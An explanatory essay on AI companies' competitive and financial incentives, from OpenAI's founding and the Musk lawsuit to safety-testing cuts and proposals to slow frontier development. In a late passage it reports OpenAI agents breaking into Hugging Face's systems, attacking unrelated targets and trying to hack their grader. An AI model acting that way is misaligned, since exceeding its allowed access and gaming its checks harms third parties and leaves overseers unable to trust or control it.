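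That month Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down. She saw "a very low probability of a good future" unless somebody did. Musk doubted he could do it in a meaningful way. Zilis evidently took the danger seriously, but she wanted to slow the rival and didn't suggest that OpenAI slow down in return.

On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman again. He said that without a dramatic change, the probability that OpenAI would be relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He thought even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

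These emails show how fear of falling behind can lead a laboratory to seek profit. To compete with a rival that has billions, it needs billions too, and few donors give that much. Musk's fear seems real, though his solution would also have put OpenAI inside a company he ran. His December email can't have started OpenAI's turn to investors, because Altman had described a new commercial venture to Microsoft in March 2018 and sent Musk draft terms for a for-profit company in August.

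OpenAI announced that company in March 2019. Its investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In a draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI said it had needed to grow "much faster than we'd planned". It also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to put safety first. This is the closest these records come to showing what OpenAI would do if its rivals were ready to slow down. But OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise, and it could decide for itself whether any rival shared its values.

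### Microsoft's "very, very worried" email

Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor, but its executives were unimpressed at first. In 2017 and early 2018, they discussed giving OpenAI more computing power at a low price. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, one executive said the cost made the idea a "non-starter". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that run AI models. But he also worried that OpenAI might go to Amazon "in a huff" and criticise Microsoft on the way out. At this point Microsoft was thinking mainly about publicity and customers for Azure, its cloud computing business.

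Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he said he had been highly dismissive while OpenAI and Google's two AI teams, DeepMind and Google Brain, were competing to build AI that played games. The laboratories then used the same equipment to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training such models, he "got very, very worried".

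Scott's example was BERT, a model Google had built to interpret text. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own version because its computing systems weren't up to the task. Google already had BERT at least six months before that, so by the time Microsoft caught up, Google had had a year to put it into products and start on larger models. Scott saw the results in a measure of how well Google's search engine answered questions, which had just jumped by 10 percentage points, and in Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence, which were "getting scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft had very capable researchers but was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

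Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day, telling her it explained "why I want us to do this". Few documents link a fear to a decision so directly. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. In return, it got rights to as much as $20 billion of OpenAI's profits, the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and a year's exclusive licence to sell one of its models. Gates had argued that Microsoft should build its own AI instead.

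Scott feared falling behind commercially in search, email and cloud computing. He mentioned no danger to humanity in the public parts of his email, though much of it is redacted. Hood was thinking about what Microsoft could gain. She noted that OpenAI's cap on profits was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make its real money from Azure if OpenAI succeeded.

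Microsoft still had both motives three years later. In April 2022, as it prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella worried in an email that OpenAI might do to his company what Microsoft had once done to IBM. He was thinking of the 1980s, when IBM let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft outgrew it. GeekWire reported that Molo showed the jury the email at the trial. According to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*, Microsoft was also projecting a return of $92 billion.

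Microsoft's fear then led to commercial pressure on OpenAI. Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes for 2022 that the goal people at the company mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment. After ChatGPT came out that November, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it and told him "sooner is best".

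### Google after ChatGPT

Google had been ahead for years. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA. But it let the public try LaMDA only in limited tests. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red", as the journalists Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in December 2022. According to an internal presentation from the same period, which Grant later described, Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up the reviews that checked whether new products were fair and ethical. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

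Google held back while it was ahead and hurried once a rival had overtaken it, as one would expect if it feared falling behind. It also changed its standard for acceptable risk, although the safety of its chatbot had not changed. The feared loss was again commercial, since people might ask a chatbot their questions instead of using the search engine that brought in most of Google's revenue. Protecting that business may also explain some of Google's earlier caution, because a chatbot that made mistakes or left no room for advertisements could have damaged it. Google's slowness before ChatGPT therefore doesn't prove that it cared more about safety.

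OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to keep Google from developing advanced AI first, but OpenAI's success made Google move faster. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. He later said the merged laboratory had sped up by pooling its computing power and returning to a "startup or entrepreneurial" way of working, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby recounted in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that Google's Gemini models improved so much that OpenAI declared its own "code red".

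### Anthropic's reason for building what it fears

Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, visited OpenAI in May 2016 and told Altman and Brockman that "no one understood what they were doing". He joined anyway, and became the person most responsible for the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

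The founders have always said that they consider advanced AI dangerous. Publicly, they give the usual reason for building it, that less careful developers would otherwise lead the field. Altman made a similar case to Musk in 2015. They also say that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe. But if each new laboratory makes the others hurry, its founders are contributing to the development they say they can't prevent.

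There isn't much independent evidence that this was the founders' real reason. The lawsuit made public the papers of OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk, but few of Anthropic's. Amodei's 2026 essays are public statements, written when the company already had a lot to sell. One early decision counts in the founders' favour. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research rather than releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and became the dominant chatbot. Anthropic lost a lot of business by waiting, though its founders couldn't have known how much they would lose, and the explanation for the delay comes from the company itself.

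In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead" for anyone to catch up afterwards. Someone who feared that a careless company would win might well believe this. But the claim also gave investors a strong reason to fund Anthropic, and the founders were making it to people who wanted a return. The document shows that the founders expected a race with a decisive lead, but it doesn't show why they wanted to win.

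### The trial of Musk v. Altman

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only two of the 26 claims in Musk's complaint were left, which alleged that the defendants had broken the terms of a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk wanted OpenAI's charitable arm to receive up to $134 billion, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and OpenAI to become a nonprofit again. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he couldn't control it.

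Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Musk's expert witness, testified that the value of AGI gave companies enormous financial incentives to be first, and that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". His account is consistent with both fear and ambition as motives. Musk's accusations were awkward because he had his own AI company, xAI. On cross-examination, Russell agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Musk's companies were developing AGI too.

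After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours on 18 May to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. No court has therefore decided whether profit displaced OpenAI's mission. Even a full verdict would have settled only whether Musk's donations had created a trust and whether the defendants had broken it. That would not show why OpenAI moved fast, since a company could rush for profit while keeping its promises to donors, or break them because it feared Google.

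The exhibits are still useful, but the lawyers' selection distorts the picture. Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted in 2017 on OpenAI remaining "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the longer call notes that OpenAI published, Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a B-corp or an ordinary company. Journalists sometimes made the distortion worse. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Brockman called his commitment to the nonprofit "a lie", but omitted the "if" that made his remark conditional.

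Both sides' documents in the lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders feared Google. The founders were writing about DeepMind in 2015 and 2016, long before they had a lawsuit to win, and the fear affected what they paid their staff. Those facts are stronger evidence than the agreement between the two sides, because both sides had a use for that fear. Musk needed OpenAI to have begun with a noble purpose so that he could accuse the others of betraying it, and OpenAI needed the same purpose to justify raising billions.

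This problem affects Scott's email less, because the email first came out in a different case, the US government's antitrust suit against Google. Its exhibit number suggests that Google's lawyers introduced it. They too had an interest, because Google benefited from showing that Microsoft had fallen behind through its own failings, but they had no stake in whether OpenAI's founders were greedy. The New York Times (2023) also reached its conclusions before Musk sued. Its reporters interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs about the rivalry between the labs, and described what they heard as a story of "ambition, fear and money".

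## How do investors and revenue set the pace?

Training an advanced model costs more than a young AI company earns, so the company needs investors. OpenAI's founders, for example, turned to investors because they expected to need billions of dollars to compete with Google. Investors put in money because they expect fast growth, and the company can grow that fast only by releasing better models often. This gives it a reason to hurry, whatever dangers its leaders first feared. Each release may take customers from rivals, who then need better models and more capital to train them.

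### What the models cost

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) reports from audited accounts that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and lost about $38.5 billion. The loss is larger than the spending because it includes accounting charges from OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* leaves out those charges and puts the loss at $21 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024.

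*OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's accounts, reports that research and development alone cost the company $19.2 billion. OpenAI would therefore have lost money even if serving its users had cost nothing. It paid its investor Microsoft $17.2 billion, about half of its total spending. OpenAI has also promised to put about $600 billion into AI infrastructure by 2030.

Growing sales have not brought profit much closer. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its adjusted losses widened (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

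The largest technology companies are in a different position, because they can pay for AI with profits from advertising, shopping and software. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks their capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lasting assets. For these companies, that now largely means data centres and the chips inside them. Their plans for 2026 grew during the year:

| Planned spending for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
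|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left over after such spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

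These companies therefore rely more on other people's money than they used to. Meta is paying only 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings once they open. A Nikkei study put Meta's off-balance-sheet debts at about $420 billion (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). By the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Commitments like these make it harder to slow down, because the company must pay whether or not it has found customers.

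### What investors expect in return

A high valuation makes capital cheaper. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that price, the new investors get less than 1 percent of the company. If the valuation were half as high, OpenAI would have to give up twice the share for the same money. A disappointing year could lower the valuation, which is a problem for a company that expects to raise more capital every year.

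The valuation depends on future growth. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, so the investors valued OpenAI at about 31 times its annual sales. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* gives projections, marked as unverified, of $105 billion in revenue by 2027 and $85 billion of cash used up over 2026 and 2027. To reach that revenue, OpenAI would have to sell about $26 billion of services a quarter, more than two and a half times what it sold in the summer of 2026.

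Companies also tell investors how large their market could become. Before its share sale, Anthropic cited a total addressable market of more than $30 trillion. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now also sells AI, predicted it could eventually make $26.5 trillion from AI. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it sold to every possible customer, so it isn't a forecast. But $30 trillion is roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. AI could earn close to that only by doing a large share of the world's work, so an investor who believes the number is paying for models far more capable than today's.

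Established companies make promises too. In October Amazon said its cloud business, which rents out computing power, could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years.

### From promises to releases

Meta shows how a financial commitment can put pressure on a single model. After its Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception in April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team under Alexandr Wang, a 29-year-old entrepreneur. Late that year, before anyone had seen the new team's models, Meta decided to spend what Zuckerberg later recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) as "like $100 billion, $200 billion". He said that when he asked Wang whether it would work, Wang replied that this wasn't clear at all.

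Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times at a meeting in Hawaii. She told him, according to Wang in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), that "this model has to work" and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". By the second quarter of 2026, Meta's free cash flow had fallen 91 percent, to $784 million. Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, in September and a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, in October. Zuckerberg and Wang were promoting that model when they told the story, which may have made the gamble sound bolder than it was. Still, Meta had spent the money before the model launched, and the people building it knew how much depended on it.

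Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in February 2026 that the company was in a "very, very relentless innovation cadence" and expected to keep it up all year (Fortune, 2026). Investors hear a remark like this as a promise of more releases.

A rival's release can then disrupt a company's plans for making money. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. At the start of December, Sam Altman declared the "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so they could improve ChatGPT, The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1. This is good evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities because of Google. It is unknown how many customers OpenAI lost, or would otherwise have lost.

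Customers can switch fairly easily, so any lead is temporary. One company reportedly spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude models in a single month. Landymore writes that many business customers have since set tighter limits or started using cheaper Chinese models for some of the work.

In December 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there was "a lot of pressure to push things" because AI companies compete with each other, and democracies with authoritarian states. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects this and similar remarks. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he "is not worried enough to delay going public". But going public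 doesn't show this, because a share sale raises money for chips, which a company afraid of falling behind would also want.

A profitable company can pay for more of its own training and rely less on investors. Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row before it sold shares to the public, but it went ahead with the sale and now has public shareholders who expect it to keep growing.

### Is it riskier to invest too little?

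On an earnings call in July 2024, Pichai made the best-known case for spending heavily. He said that for Google, "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He argued that if Google built too much, it could still use the data centres for many purposes over many years.

In September 2025, Zuckerberg told the Access podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had built as if it would take five, he said, the company would be out of position for what he thought would be the most valuable technology in history.

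Executives were still making versions of this argument in October 2026, after their spending had roughly doubled. Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, defended building ahead of demand by saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (quoted in Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Andy Jassy of Amazon told investors that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity wouldn't last that long.

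The argument resembles a standard problem in operations research, in which a newspaper seller must decide how many papers to buy before knowing the demand. If being one paper short costs the seller *u* and having one too many costs *o*, the seller does best by buying enough to meet demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*). Likewise, if a shortage costs a cloud company four times as much as a surplus of the same size, it should build enough to have an 80 percent chance of meeting demand. It will then usually have spare capacity, so idle data centres wouldn't prove that the decision was foolish.

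Competition makes a shortage more expensive. A customer whom Google can't serve may sign a long contract with Amazon, so *u* includes the later sales that Google loses. Both companies therefore have a reason to build for the same customer, though only one will get the business. So the industry can build too much even if each company's decision is sensible.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, drew a different conclusion. He said in February 2025 that he expected companies to overbuild and looked forward to renting the surplus cheaply. But Microsoft kept building too, and planned to spend about $170 billion in 2026.

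When these executives talk to shareholders, they describe a commercial loss. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence on its October 2026 earnings call. On the podcast, Zuckerberg said Meta was interested in superintelligence because it would help Meta run the company better and build new products. This doesn't rule out private fears about human extinction, which executives would be unlikely to discuss on an earnings call, but the public case for spending doesn't depend on such fears.

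Inside a company like Google, fear of falling behind is hard to distinguish from commercial ambition. Google's search business brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its growth had slowed from 19 percent at the start of the year to 12 percent, so Google's fear of losing searches to chatbots still has some basis. Its cloud revenue more than doubled, which gives it reason to build even if no rival threatens it, and the same data centres serve both search and cloud.

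Proof that every rival had slowed down would probably remove only some of the pressure on companies like Google and Microsoft. Google would have less need to defend its search engine, but it would still have cloud customers to win. Microsoft would be in a similar position. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

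### Does competition shorten safety testing?

The best-documented cases concern OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, launched that May, into about a week. Staff said leaders had fixed the launch date in advance, and one said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful. It presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. That looks like an attempt to upstage Google, but the date alone doesn't show why the tests were so short.

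In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing and attributed the change to competitive pressure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

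OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the change, since a computer can ask a model thousands of prepared questions overnight. It is less convincing for dangers that testers find only by exploring. One person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests.

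Staff departures also provide some evidence. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of AGI had left. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems. Resigning is different from being dismissed to save money, however, and several of the researchers who resigned moved to Anthropic, which competes in the same race.

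The gaps between releases have shrunk as well. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, three more months to reach GPT-5.1, and another four weeks to reach GPT-5.2. These numbers exaggerate the change, because OpenAI released other important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the later versions were smaller updates. A small update may also need less testing.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Testing got shorter as competition grew, but automation and the testers' experience also grew over the same years. The insiders who blamed competition were close to the decisions, so their accounts are useful evidence, though many were already unhappy with the company. A better study would compare the tests of models released just after a rival's launch with the tests of models released in quieter months, but companies seldom publish the dates it would need.

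In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions are strict, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

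### What might slow the companies down

Investors and customers also punish haste. When Google introduced its chatbot Bard, an advertisement showed it making a mistake about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value in a day. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users absurdly. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because users in a trial seemed to like it. The company's wish to please customers had helped cause the mistake, though it fixed the mistake quickly because of the bad publicity.

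Lawsuits can change what a company sells. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with them in November 2025, after families sued over harm to teenagers. Insurers can add to the pressure. That same month, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If businesses have to pay for their own AI accidents, they have a stronger reason to choose reliable models, which gives developers a reason to test more.

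These brakes work best on frequent harms that a court can trace to a particular product. They work badly on a small chance of catastrophe, because no insurer could cover the damage and the developer can lose at most everything it owns, which may be far less than the damage.

Investors' doubts can also slow AI development, and by late 2026 many investors feared a bubble, in which people pay far more for companies than the profits will ever justify. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in November, "It's already a bubble." The investment bank Jefferies had warned that the most likely outcome of the boom was massive destruction of American capital (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). The International Monetary Fund was worried about deals in which a company invests in an AI developer that has promised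 to buy its services. If the developer fails, the investor loses both its stake and its customer.

Share prices reacted to the spending several times during the year. Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent in a day in July, and the fall sped up after the company raised its spending plans (Capital Brief, 2026). Meta's shares fell more than 11 percent over five days that month after it too promised to spend more, according to *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (Tangermann, 2026). In October Alphabet lost almost 13 percent, or $500 billion, in its worst trading day ever. Investors were at least as worried about the slowdown in search as about the data centres, so only part of that fall can be read as a demand for restraint.

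In any case, the companies didn't obey. Of the four, only Microsoft lowered its spending plans in October, by $5 billion, because suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon and Google said they would spend much more in 2027, and Fitzgerald expects the four companies' total to reach about a trillion dollars. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, as Google's founders do at Alphabet, so unhappy shareholders can sell but can't overrule them. OpenAI depends more on investors' mood. They were unenthusiastic enough to make it postpone its share sale, but still gave it $11 billion a few weeks later.

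Executives also tend to see excess in other people's plans. Altman said in September that he was worried about the world's building plans but not OpenAI's. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that railway and internet companies had borrowed too much in earlier booms and that many went out of business when demand fell short for a few years.

A crash could slow AI development by leaving developers with fewer chips, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. A company that is running out of money has a reason to release its next model early and start charging for it, and to cut safety researchers, who bring in no revenue.

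## What happened when companies were asked to slow down?

No AI company has yet had proof that all its rivals had slowed down, so nobody knows how a company would respond to such proof. But since 2023, campaigners, employees and executives have several times asked the companies to slow down. The companies have also written policies about what they will do if their rivals are careless.

### After the pause letter

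The open letter of March 2023 asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading labs announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. Anthropic was raising money that spring for a model it hoped would be ten times as capable as the best AI at the time, and it released Claude 2 in July.

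OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. Altman said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he complained lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 and building products on it.

Most of the people who signed had no large model to stop training. Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, released new language models in April, but they were far smaller than GPT-4, so the letter didn't cover them. A pause would have disrupted little of the work at companies like his, and it would have held back the market leader.

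Elon Musk had a similar interest. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the letter. In July he announced it as xAI, saying he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well. In November xAI released a chatbot, Grok, which was weaker than GPT-4. Musk may therefore have kept to the letter's terms, but a six-month pause would have given him time to catch up. He had also been warning about AI since long before xAI existed, so he could have signed out of both self-interest and concern.

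The labs' refusal is consistent with either commercial ambition or fear of rivals. An ambitious company would have ignored the letter, and a fearful one would probably have ignored it too, because it had no way to check that its rivals had stopped.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Later in 2023 the companies began publishing safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published its framework in September. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

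That promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024 Anthropic added in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

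Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, it says, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise because it expected this problem, before competition had forced it to choose.

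The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that once AI can do the work of a top research team, a developer should make a strong case that even a powerful state couldn't steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to keep to the stricter standard when it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

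A fearful company in the two-company example would make the same promise to slow down if it was confident enough that its rival would too. But Anthropic has given up little so far by making the promise, and Anthropic itself decides when it is confident enough. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, but doesn't promise stricter safeguards if rivals adopt them. When it announced the revision, OpenAI said that, besides the conditions already described, the change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought comment from Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter.

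Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month reserved its strictest measures for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so those measures might not apply if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

Each of these clauses is defensible on its own, since a company achieves little by holding back if its rivals release something equally dangerous. But together they mean that one careless developer could give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

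### Amodei's call to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, according to the writer Amee Vanderpool.

A few weeks later OpenAI did slow down on its own. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and it had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and was holding off on its largest planned run of this kind. It was also rewriting its safety framework. Even a purely commercial company might have done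 this, because a second break-in could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. By November OpenAI had released Astra and an improved version.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a broader slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

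His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. A large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

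- Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

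Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers in 2026 could learn a great deal from the models they had.

This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but the pause letter also asked for time to write shared safety rules and arrange outside audits, which didn't require more capable models. Three years later, Amodei was still asking for common standards and independent evaluators, which might have been in place sooner if companies had started work on them in 2023.

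He also claimed that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". The two-company example supports the claim about commercial advantage, because if both companies slow down, each keeps its customers and saves the money it would have spent on racing. So a company's support for a coordinated slowdown is weak evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit.

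Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Agreeing did not require either man to stop anything. Altman's promise about evaluators was more specific, and outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

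### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law and described Anthropic's voluntary measures. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

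Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each one before using it in research to make future models more capable. It had begun working with embedded evaluators. More than 100 technical employees were moving from teams that make models more capable to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

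Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

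The two estimates measure different things. Anthropic is starting one training run six weeks late, but its other research continues. Researchers can use the delay to find better training methods, so the run that starts in January may make up much of the lost time.

Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, because it would apply to one model after another. If Anthropic kept to it for as long as AI was taking over AI research, the median delay in the group's model would be about two weeks for the full automation of that research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei suggested that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

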